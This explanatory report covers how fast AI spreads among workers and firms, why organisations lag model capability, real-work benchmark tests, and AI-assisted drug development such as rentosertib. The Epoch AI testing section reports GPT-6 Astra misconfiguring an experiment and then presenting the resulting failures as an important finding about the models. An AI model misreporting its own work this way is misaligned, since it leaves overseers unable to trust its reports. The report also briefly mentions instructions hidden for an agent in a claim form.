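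The polling company Gallup found that AI use at work continued to grow in 2026. In February, 50 percent of employees used AI and 13 percent used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). By the third quarter, 53 percent used it and 16 percent used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). Gallup's total includes people who use AI only a few times a year, so the rise in daily use probably matters more.

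Daily use also grew outside work. In polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August (Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that 62 percent of adults under 65 use AI. Almost 90 percent of those users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. That would be about 16 percent of adults under 65, close to Edelman's 19 percent.

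Time spent using AI is a better measure of how heavily people use it than the number of users. In August 2026, American workers spent 5.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI, according to the tracker. If the 40.5 percent who used it worked average hours, each spent about 13 percent of their time on it, or five hours in a 40-hour week. Users reported time savings equal to 2.1 percent of all working hours, or about two hours a week each. These are workers' own estimates, and they don't show what people did with the time they saved.

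*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use AI for many kinds of task, but in most of those occupations fewer than half of the workers use it. People who do nearly the same work can therefore differ in whether they use AI, so a tool's usefulness for a job can't fully explain who adopts it.

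### From a quarter of firms to 88 percent

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. The share for all firms was about 18 percent at the end of 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). It had grown by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, but the Census Bureau then changed its method, so earlier figures aren't directly comparable with later ones.

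A quarter of firms can use AI while 40 percent of workers do because most firms are small and the Census Bureau's figure counts each firm once, regardless of size. For example, an economy might have 90 firms with 10 employees each and 10 firms with 500. If all the large firms and 15 of the small ones use AI, that is 25 percent of firms, but they employ 87 percent of the workers. If half of those workers use AI, about 44 percent of all workers do. Employees may also use a chatbot without their employer knowing.

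The consulting company McKinsey found much higher adoption. In its 2025 survey, which Stanford HAI's report summarises, 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. McKinsey surveyed many large companies, and an organisation with one AI project in its marketing department would count as using AI. The share of organisations that had put AI agents into wide use was in single digits for nearly every type of work, though it reached 24 percent for software engineering at technology companies.

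McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that even fewer companies, 37 percent, reported any effect of AI on operating profit, little changed from a year earlier. The figure relies on managers' judgement and includes very small effects. AI use has spread among firms much faster than its effect on profits, and the next section explains why.

US firms reported the highest AI adoption in a survey of senior executives in seven countries, cited by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. But Britain, Canada and Australia, which were also in the survey, all rank above the United States in Microsoft's estimates of individual use.

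### Compared with electricity, telephones and computers

Generative AI has spread faster than earlier technologies, although the available figures measure different things:

| Technology | Who counts as an adopter | Starting point | Adoption in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Households | Almost no users | 70% after about 40 years |
| Telephone | Households | Almost no users | 70% after about 60 years |
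| Computer | People aged 18–64 | IBM PC, 1981 | 69% after 22 years |
| Internet | People aged 18–64 | Open to commercial traffic, 1995 | 76% after 14 years |
| Generative AI | People aged 18–64 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 53% after 3 years |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's reconstruction and the others from Stanford HAI's report. Epoch AI also fitted trend lines to older technologies, mostly home appliances and electronics. On these trends, technologies from around 1900 took about 40 years to reach 70 percent of households, while those from around 2000 took about 17. If ChatGPT had followed the same pattern, it would have taken about 8 years to reach 10 percent of Americans and 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. Epoch AI estimates that 10 percent used it weekly after just under two years, and 30 percent about six months later.

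The trend includes only technologies that eventually reached 70 percent, so it leaves out the failures. The starting date for AI is also debatable. Counting from the 2020 release of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, would add about two years, but AI would still be ahead of the computer and the internet. Those two could also be given earlier starting dates, since people could buy home computers before the IBM PC and use the internet before 1995. Moving all three dates back would preserve much of AI's lead.

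Comparing AI use by individuals with electricity adoption by households makes AI adoption look slower than it was. Electricity in a house reaches everyone who lives there, but a person counts as an AI user only if they use it themselves. AI adoption would be higher if it were measured by household.

The biggest difference is that a home computer was expensive, while ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. Other apps might be a fairer comparison. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, faster than Instagram or Spotify. According to Epoch AI, the most plausible exceptions are the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads, which also needed no new device.

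Generative AI quickly reached the people who were easiest to reach and has since spread more slowly. In the Real-Time Population Survey, adoption was 44.6 percent in August 2024 and 60.8 percent two years later. If the ceiling is 100 percent, this growth fits a logistic curve with a slope of about 0.33 per year, a third as steep as the curve in Griliches's hybrid corn example. The same curve extended backwards would put adoption at 31 percent on the day ChatGPT came out. Actual adoption was close to zero, so it must have grown faster before August 2024.

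### Few people pay, and a few use a great deal

Most people who use AI don't pay for it. In January 2024, 6 million of ChatGPT's 110 million users (5.5 percent) had a paid subscription. By April 2025, 20 million of 500 million (4 percent) did. These figures come from press reports that Epoch AI collected. The number of subscribers more than tripled, but the number of free users grew faster. Free users mostly had weaker models or strict limits on the best ones, so the typical user was not using the best AI available.

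Use per person still grew quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in October 2024 that the company was handling 50 times as many tokens as in November 2023. ChatGPT had only 2.5 to 3 times as many users, which suggests that tokens per user grew up to 20-fold. Altman didn't say whether the token count included input, and longer answers could account for some of the growth.

The heaviest use is in programming. Computer and mathematical tasks made up close to 40 percent of the use of Anthropic's Claude throughout 2025, according to Stanford HAI's report. By Microsoft's count, the number of GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold increase. The share of the world's working-age people using AI grew by only about 18 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter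 of 2026.

A few companies therefore have a large effect on total use. In the estimate described earlier, Meta's employees averaged roughly a million output tokens each per day, which equals about 250 ChatGPT messages at the 4,000 tokens per message that Epoch AI assumed for 2025.

### Switching to a new model

Existing customers can move to a new model much faster than new customers arrive. In 2025, Epoch AI found that almost all paid use of Anthropic's models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, moved to the newest model within two months. A company whose software already sends requests to one model can often switch to another by changing a single setting and checking that its product still works.

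Google's customers were less consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from generating all of the tokens from Gemini models to generating less than half within about a month of the first Gemini 2.5 releases, but it remained the most used single model. Cheap models can keep customers who don't need the extra ability. Zhang, Zhang and Xu's more recent OpenRouter data show a similar split, with programmers switching quickly and translators hardly at all.

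Epoch AI compares these changes with phone updates. Half of eligible iPhones had moved from iOS 17 to iOS 18 after about five weeks, and 70 percent after about five months. In both cases, the user has already chosen the product, paid for it and learned how to use it. Two months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a new capability takes to reach paying programmers, but not of how long it takes to reach a hospital that has never used AI. Subscribers can switch as soon as a new model appears in their app, while free users have to wait until the company offers it to them, as with Anthropic's Fable.

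### Scientists

Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI as a research method (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Nature, 2026). They applied it to 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI, or less than 1 percent.

This figure is low partly because the study covers 45 years, including decades when few scientists had access to useful AI. It also measures something different from the surveys of workers, because it includes older kinds of machine learning, such as programs that classify images of cells, and can miss chatbot use that scientists don't mention in their papers, such as writing code or correcting English. Because publication takes time, papers from 2025 partly reflect tools scientists used a year or more earlier.

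Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier. AI may have caused some of this, but well-funded and ambitious scientists may also have been more likely to adopt it. Either way, younger researchers who see AI users doing well have a reason to try it.

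The effects on science as a whole were less favourable. Research using AI covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22 percent less. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards fields that already have plenty of data. If so, uptake will be quickest in those fields, and a total count of papers using AI will not show how little has changed in the others.

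## Why organisations adopt more slowly than models improve

A company can buy access to a leading model in minutes, but changing its working practices can take months or years. This may be why most of the organisations McKinsey surveys use AI but only 37 percent report any effect on profit. Or the models may still be unable to do much of the work. Researchers and AI companies disagree about how much each factor contributes to the delay.

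### From buying access to changing the work

Suppose an insurance company wants an AI agent to handle small claims. Its lawyers have to check whether the company may send customers' medical records to an AI provider. Its security staff have to work out what would happen if a fraudster hid instructions to the agent in a claim form. Someone has to decide which files the agent can read and how large a payment it can make without approval. If the claims are in a thirty-year-old database, programmers have to connect the agent to it. Employees have to learn when to overrule the agent, and managers have to find other work for the people who used to process the claims. The company also has to decide who is responsible if the agent wrongly rejects a claim.

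Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described similar steps in his February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. A single developer can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, immediately. At a large company, it first has to pass legal, security and compliance reviews. Senior managers have to decide whether it is worth perhaps $50 million, then explain the decision to managers two levels below them and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. An old program that checks software before release may also need rewriting, which Amodei said the model can do, but only after someone tells it to.

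Companies have good reasons to keep people checking AI output. Fortune (2026) reports that the consulting firm Deloitte gave government clients in Australia and Canada reports full of fabrications, and that a law firm apologised for fake AI-generated citations in a bankruptcy filing. AI developers keep some checks too. Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken software pipeline, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

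There are few measurements of how long adoption takes. Amodei said that start-ups and keen individual developers adopt a product like Claude Code "many months" before a large food company does. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally et al., 2025) reported that the fastest mid-sized companies took about 90 days to move from pilot to full use, while large companies took nine months or more. These are rough figures from interviews, and they cover only projects that got past the pilot stage.

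If approval takes nine months and covers only one model version, a company whose supplier releases a new model every three months will always be three releases behind. The company can avoid this by approving the supplier instead of each model, but then it has to check that every new version still works in its own systems.

AI can shorten some of these steps much more than others. Suppose the legal and security reviews take 12 weeks, connecting the old software takes another 12, and training staff and redesigning jobs take 16, for a total of 40 weeks. If AI cuts the software work to two weeks, the project still takes 30. Even without AI, doing the reviews and the software work at the same time would save 12 weeks.

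### Factories and electric motors

Economists often compare computers and AI with electric power, which took decades to make factories much more productive. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) made this comparison when companies had bought many computers but productivity statistics showed little gain. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half, and the large productivity gains came in the 1920s.

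In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that drove all the machines through belts. Owners often built factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the engine. At first, many replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little about how people worked.

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also stop one machine for repairs without stopping the others. David calculated that growth in electric motor capacity could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Many owners had waited because their old factories still worked and were expensive to replace. Expanding industries could electrify earlier because they were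 building new factories anyway.

A company that adds AI to its existing process may be making the same mistake as the owners who kept the shafts. Suppose an insurance claim takes two hours of work but ten days to settle, because it waits in turn for four people. If AI halves the work, the customer still waits almost ten days. Most of the delay disappears only if the company lets one person, or the AI agent, settle the claim without passing it on.

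A company can change an office process without putting up a building, so AI adoption may not take as long as the switch to electric motors did. But old software, contracts and job descriptions can last as long as a factory, and replacing them is hard to justify while they still work well enough. New companies don't have this problem, so they may adopt AI faster, as expanding industries did with electric motors.

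### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why productivity can appear to fall while companies are making changes like these. Companies have to invest in new processes, training and software before a technology such as AI pays off. Much of this investment doesn't appear in official statistics, because companies don't sell the results.

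For example, a company with 100 employees might produce $10 million worth of goods a year. For two years, ten of them redesign its processes instead, and the company produces only $9 million a year. In the third year, all 100 make goods again, and the new processes let them produce $11 million. Measured output per employee falls by 10 percent and then jumps by 22 percent, because the statistics don't count the redesign work, which was worth about $1 million a year. If they did, total output would stay at $10 million for the first two years and then rise by 10 percent.

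Economists calculate productivity growth roughly as

productivity growth = growth in measured output − growth in measured inputs

At first, productivity calculations don't count an organisation's new processes as an output, so productivity growth looks too low. Later, they don't count those processes as an input, so growth looks too high. As a result, measured productivity dips and then rises in a J shape. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed when they included the hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software.

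The J-curve could explain why so few companies report higher profits from AI, but the dip alone doesn't show that gains will follow, because a company that spends two years on a useless redesign would have the same dip. The theory also doesn't predict how long the dip will last.

### The argument that people set the pace

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, but still expect its largest effects to take decades. They think organisations learn new ways of working by trial and error and adopt AI more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that better models would do little to speed this up.

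Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still hold that the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on model capabilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but disagree with people who think a superintelligent AI would overcome every obstacle. They also disagree with those who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, citing as an example resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They think people who find a bottleneck should ask how to remove it. If reforms can remove bottlenecks, the delay depends partly on what institutions choose to do and might not last decades.

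The weakest step in the argument is the claim that better models won't speed up organisational change much. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't design a new factory, AI can write new software and draft a new process. A new company could also build its business around AI and sell the finished service. An insurer could then pay that company to process its claims without redesigning its own department. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the insurer would still have to approve the contract, check the results and answer to its regulator. But contracting with one supplier is usually quicker than reorganising thousands of jobs.

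### Whether diffusion is an excuse

Patel told Amodei that "diffusion is cope", meaning that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that a model can't do the job. He pointed out that companies hire people all the time and pay more than $50 trillion in wages, although hiring is slow and risky. He argued that AI should be easier to bring in because it can read a company's files and messages within minutes, and copies can share what they know. Once a company has tested one copy, it can use as many more as it likes without the fresh risk that comes with each new employee. Patel concluded that if AI could do the same work as these employees, companies would already be using it widely in their place.

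He thinks the main thing AI lacks is the ability to learn on the job. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. For years he has built AI tools for tasks such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, and he rates their work about seven out of ten. He still hires people for these tasks because he can't teach the models to improve over time as he can an employee.

Amodei replied that coding agents don't need months on the job, because they can read a company's existing code. Patel said this was why AI had progressed so fast in programming, and doubted that many other jobs have such a complete written record. If Patel is right, companies may have to write down much of what their experienced employees know before AI can replace them. That would take time, but a model that could learn by working with people wouldn't need the written record, so the model's limits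 would be partly responsible for the delay, along with the organisation.

The comparison with hiring also leaves out how much practice companies have at hiring people. They have developed employment contracts, references, training courses and rules about who is responsible for employees' mistakes, and may now have to develop equivalents for AI.

Claude Code is a stronger counterexample. Amodei said there was no reason for a developer at a large company to adopt it later than one at a start-up, yet large companies take many months longer. Both would be using the same model, so its abilities can't easily explain the difference, though they could explain part of it if large companies have older and more complicated code. Patel accepted that slow diffusion could cause a slight delay. He objected mainly to the claim that AI already matches people in general and only adoption is missing, a claim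 Amodei doesn't believe either.

### Fast, but not infinitely fast

Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, though "not infinitely fast". He believes models are improving exponentially and adoption follows on a second exponential curve. Companies skip some of their usual purchasing steps for a product as useful as Claude Code, but the other steps still take time. His main evidence is that Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year up to 2025. He thinks a very capable AI could keep growth at three- to tenfold a year even after revenue reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

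However, revenue measures how much customers buy, and a company can buy a lot of AI before its work changes much. The first customers may also be the ones who find AI easiest to use, such as software companies. Amodei's position is difficult to disprove because it allows for anything from a short delay to several years. His growth prediction is easier to check, because growth well below threefold a year would count against him if models kept improving and chips were available.

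Even at Anthropic, which doesn't have to decide whether to buy Claude, AI at first sped up the work much less than its heavy use might suggest. Amodei said in the interview that models were writing 90 percent of the company's code, but he estimated that coding models sped up its work by only 15 to 20 percent in total, up from 5 percent six months earlier.

The effect may be larger now. The testing organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought help from AI probably explained most of the increase. But The Rundown AI notes that this wasn't a controlled experiment, that Anthropic had redacted much of the most useful evidence, and that the gain might not extend to research with less clear goals.

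### Models tested on real work

An organisation that wants to automate its work can test whether ability is the problem by giving models that work, as Epoch AI did. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Hong, Burnham and Bye graded each result against the requirements Epoch AI sets for its employees (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A score of 100 percent would mean that AI could take over the task.

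The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Hong and colleagues point out that this score doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier requirements, and a person would still have had to find and fix their mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but designed a graph too cluttered to read easily, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

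Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the employee standard on any task in the November round. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although their scores on Epoch AI's benchmark index are almost the same. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Two Claude models did reach the contractor standard at analysing a data centre.

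These results support Patel's view, because Epoch AI had access to the models and wanted them to succeed. It also adopted AI readily once a model was good enough. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI partly automated that step in its daily work. It then removed the task from the test, so it is less surprising that no model passed any task. Epoch AI is a small organisation that studies AI, so its work may be harder to automate than most office work, and its staff are probably quicker than most to adopt AI.

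Other tests give very different impressions of how ready AI is:

| Test | What the models had to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting | 75.5% |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Epoch AI's own work | 82% of requirements on average, but no task fully met |
| GDPx | Very hard tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance | 12% |

The first result comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, and the last from *GDPx* by Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026). Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed APEX-Agents and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They concluded that high scores would not show that AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and come with most of what a model needs. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended work. When they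 had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can earn a high return from the best models. If they are right, AI could have large economic effects while the average company still hardly uses it.

### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI's researchers have the company's newest models and strong reasons to use them. OpenAI published estimates of how often coding agents completed their work without human help in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

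| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the models may have improved less than the table suggests. For example, suppose agents succeed at 80 percent of one kind of task and 20 percent of another. If the easier kind rises from 5 to 43 percent of all tasks, overall success doubles from 23 to 46 percent with the same model. Learning what to delegate is part of adopting AI, so OpenAI's figures combine improvements in the models with improvements in how people use them.

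An agent can be valuable even if it often needs help. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep access to the best agents for three months. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It expected overall progress to be slower than the growth in code and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

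### Tasks AI could do and tasks people use it for

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) compares the tasks AI could in theory help with to the tasks people use Claude for. The theoretical figures come from earlier ratings of whether a language model, sometimes with extra software, could at least halve the time a task takes. By that measure, AI could help with 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude's observed use covered 33 percent.

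Slow organisations may not explain the whole difference, because the ratings don't show that a model can do a task reliably or without a person. Some of the missing use may also be on ChatGPT or other services, which Anthropic's data don't cover. Massenkoff and McCrory list limits on the models as a possible reason, along with outside obstacles such as laws, special software and the need for human checks. For example, they didn't see Claude authorising drug refills for pharmacies. A model could probably help with the paperwork, but the law restricts who may approve a prescription.

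### How to tell the two causes apart

A company could measure how much the model's ability and its own organisation each limit its use of AI by testing the model on a representative sample of its tasks. It would give the model the same files, tools and instructions as an employee, then have experts grade the results without knowing who produced them. Suppose the model meets the employee standard on 30 of 100 tasks, but the company uses it for only 10 of those. Of the 90 tasks done without AI, 70 are beyond the model's ability, and the other 20 are due to the organisation.

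Repeating the test with a better model would help settle the dispute:

| | Tasks the model can do | Tasks the company uses it for | Unused ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| A year later, if the organisation is slow | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| A year later, if ability was the main limit | 60 | 55 | 5 |

The middle row would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and the last row would support Patel's. Amodei's view would fit a company that started in the middle row but caught up within another year or two.

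The company would also have to record how long its employees spent preparing the model for the test. If they spent six months writing instructions that a new colleague wouldn't have needed, the model is less capable than its score suggests. The company should also count the cost of checking the results, which can cancel out much of the saving.

Companies that stay with one model for a long time could provide evidence of what limits their use of AI, without a special test. If they keep finding new uses for the model, it could already do more than they were using it for. If their use grows only when they switch to a better model, with no change in their procedures, the old model's ability probably limited their use.

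## How AI-assisted discoveries reach patients

Some delays remain even when an organisation has a capable model and wants to move fast. To find out whether a medicine still works after a year, researchers have to give it to patients for a year. AI has sped up the search for new medicines, but testing them in people still takes most of the time. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

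### From a target to a prescription

Most new medicines start with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that blocks or changes the protein, then adjust the molecule until the body absorbs it well and it does little harm. After tests in cells and animals, the company developing the drug asks a regulator for permission to test it in people.

Phase 1 trials check a drug's safety, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials compare doses and look for signs that the drug helps patients. Phase 3 trials test it in hundreds or thousands of patients, often against a placebo. If the regulator approves the drug, insurers or health services decide whether to pay for it, and doctors decide whether to prescribe it.

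| Stage | Typical time | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, cell and animal tests | 3 to 6 years | Very few |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | About 50% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | About 40% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | About 50%, including review |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | Included above |
| Payment and prescribing | Often several years | Varies |

The time for the first stage comes from *AI in Drug Discovery*. The trial and review times add up to 10.5 years and come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, which uses data from 2011 to 2020. Santoro (2026) gives the pass rates for Phases 1 and 2. The 50 percent pass rate for Phase 3 follows from an overall approval rate of about 10 percent for drugs that enter trials.

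Companies use AI mostly in the first stage, to choose targets and design molecules. They are also starting to use it to find patients, prepare trial sites and handle data, but trials aren't getting shorter overall. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that clinical development time rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Reports and Publications*, the gaps between trials, when companies decide whether and how to continue, grew by three months.

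### Speeding up one part

If AI speeds up only part of a process, the new total time as a share of the old one is

new time = f/s + (1 − f)

where f is the share of the old time that the part took and s is how many times faster it becomes. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose discovery takes 3 of the 10 years it takes to develop a drug, and AI makes it ten times faster. Then f is 0.3, s is 10 and the new time is 0.03 + 0.7 = 0.73 of the old, or 7.3 years. Instant discovery would still leave 7 years. Making the other 7 years just twice as fast would save more, because the total would fall to 6.5 years.

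The formula follows a single drug, but AI can also increase the number of drugs to test. If each drug that enters trials has a 10 percent chance of approval, a company that tests ten at once has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one approved. New medicines would then arrive more often, even though each drug takes just as long to get through. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, had chosen 31 candidates by July 2026 and had permission to test 13 of them in people. More trials need more patients, doctors and money, so a large increase in candidates could slow enrolment.

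AI could also reduce the number of failures, and it matters a great deal which ones. Santoro puts the average cost of a trial at about $4 million in Phase 1, $13 million in Phase 2 and at least $20 million in Phase 3. With the pass rates given earlier, a company has to start about ten drugs to get one approved:

| Change | Phase 1 trials | Phase 2 trials | Phase 3 trials | Trial costs per approved drug |
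|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 2 | $145 million |
| Phase 1 pass rate rises to 85% | 5.9 | 5 | 2 | $129 million |
| Phase 2 pass rate rises to 60% | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2 | $110 million |

The much larger improvement in Phase 1 saves less, because drugs that would have failed there instead fail in later, more expensive trials. These figures cover only the direct costs of average trials. Santoro puts the full cost of bringing a drug to market at about $2.6 billion.

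Finally, regulators and companies can redesign the trials. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. This shortens development by about three years, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* finds a smaller effect for FDA programmes that give companies extra help with promising drugs. Rare-disease drugs in these programmes took a median of 7.2 years from first trial to application, compared with 8.2 years for the others. The cancer drug adagrasib took 2.9 years. Drugs that work unusually well are more likely to qualify, so the programmes may not account for the whole difference.

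### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis.

AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describe how Insilico's software ranked possible targets by combining data from patients' tissue with maps of protein interactions and text from papers, trials and grant applications. The researchers limited the search to a class of proteins that drugs can often block, and favoured ones that nobody had tried as a target for this disease. The protein TNIK ranked first. A second program then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. The first molecules bound to TNIK strongly, but they dissolved poorly and liver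 enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team had to improve them.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies TNIK as a target |
| About mid-2021 | It chooses the molecule, some 18 months later |
| About mid-2022 | It completes the first safety tests in people |
| April 2023 | The Phase 2a trial starts in China |
| June 2025 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the Phase 2a results |
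| September 2026 | The first patient in Phase 3 gets a dose |
| November 2028 | Planned: the last patient joins |
| December 2029 | Planned: first results |
| March 2030 | Planned: application for approval |
| September 2030 | Planned: approval |

The planned dates come from *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), and the Phase 2a start date comes from *Insilico’s AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II* (GEN).

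In the Phase 2a trial, 71 patients took either rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The three rentosertib groups took 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day or 60 milligrams once a day. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. In the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, this volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95 percent interval: 10.9 to 185.9). In the 17 who took the placebo, it fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres (95 percent interval for the change: −116.1 to 75.6). A rough calculation from these figures puts the difference between the two groups at 119 millilitres, with a 95 percent interval from just below zero to about 240, so the result is promising but could still be due to chance.

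The trial mainly tested safety. Between 71 and 83 percent of patients in each group had at least one side effect or other medical problem. There were 7 serious cases among the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, compared with 3 among the 17 on placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025). Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

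Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who wasn't involved, raised further doubts when Saintsing interviewed him for *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*. Some patients in the trial also took an older drug, either nintedanib or pirfenidone, and rentosertib gave them no additional benefit. Cruwys thinks a drug that can't add to existing treatment would struggle to find a market, especially since the older drugs are about to become cheaper. He also pointed out that Insilico had relied on the field's usual datasets and animal models, and that most drugs developed this way have failed in later trials.

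The Phase 3 trial will give 320 patients rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September 2026, and the company plans for approval four years later. The plan allots 26 months to recruiting patients, 12 to treating the last one recruited, and 10 to analysing the results, preparing the application and waiting for the regulator. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says AI saves a lot of time before a drug candidate is ready, but after that the company moves at the same pace as other developers.

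If everything goes to plan, rentosertib will have taken about 10 years and 9 months to go from target to approval. Insilico says it reaches a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. By that comparison, AI shortened rentosertib's total development time by 9 to 19 percent.

### How AI-found drugs do in trials

The most quoted success rates come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024). *Redefining drug discovery* reports that by the end of 2023, 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1 had passed (88 percent), compared with 40 to 65 percent for drugs in general. In Phase 2, about 40 percent passed, which is normal. According to Santoro, if later success rates stay the same, the chance that a drug reaches the market rises from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent.

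*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains the difference between the phases. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 also tests whether acting on the target helps patients. Software can learn chemistry from large collections of past results, but it has much less data on what causes a disease.

Even the Phase 1 advantage is uncertain. With 24 molecules, the true pass rate could be from about 68 to 97 percent. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that many of the drugs act on well-studied targets, where unexpected safety problems are less likely however the company found the molecule.

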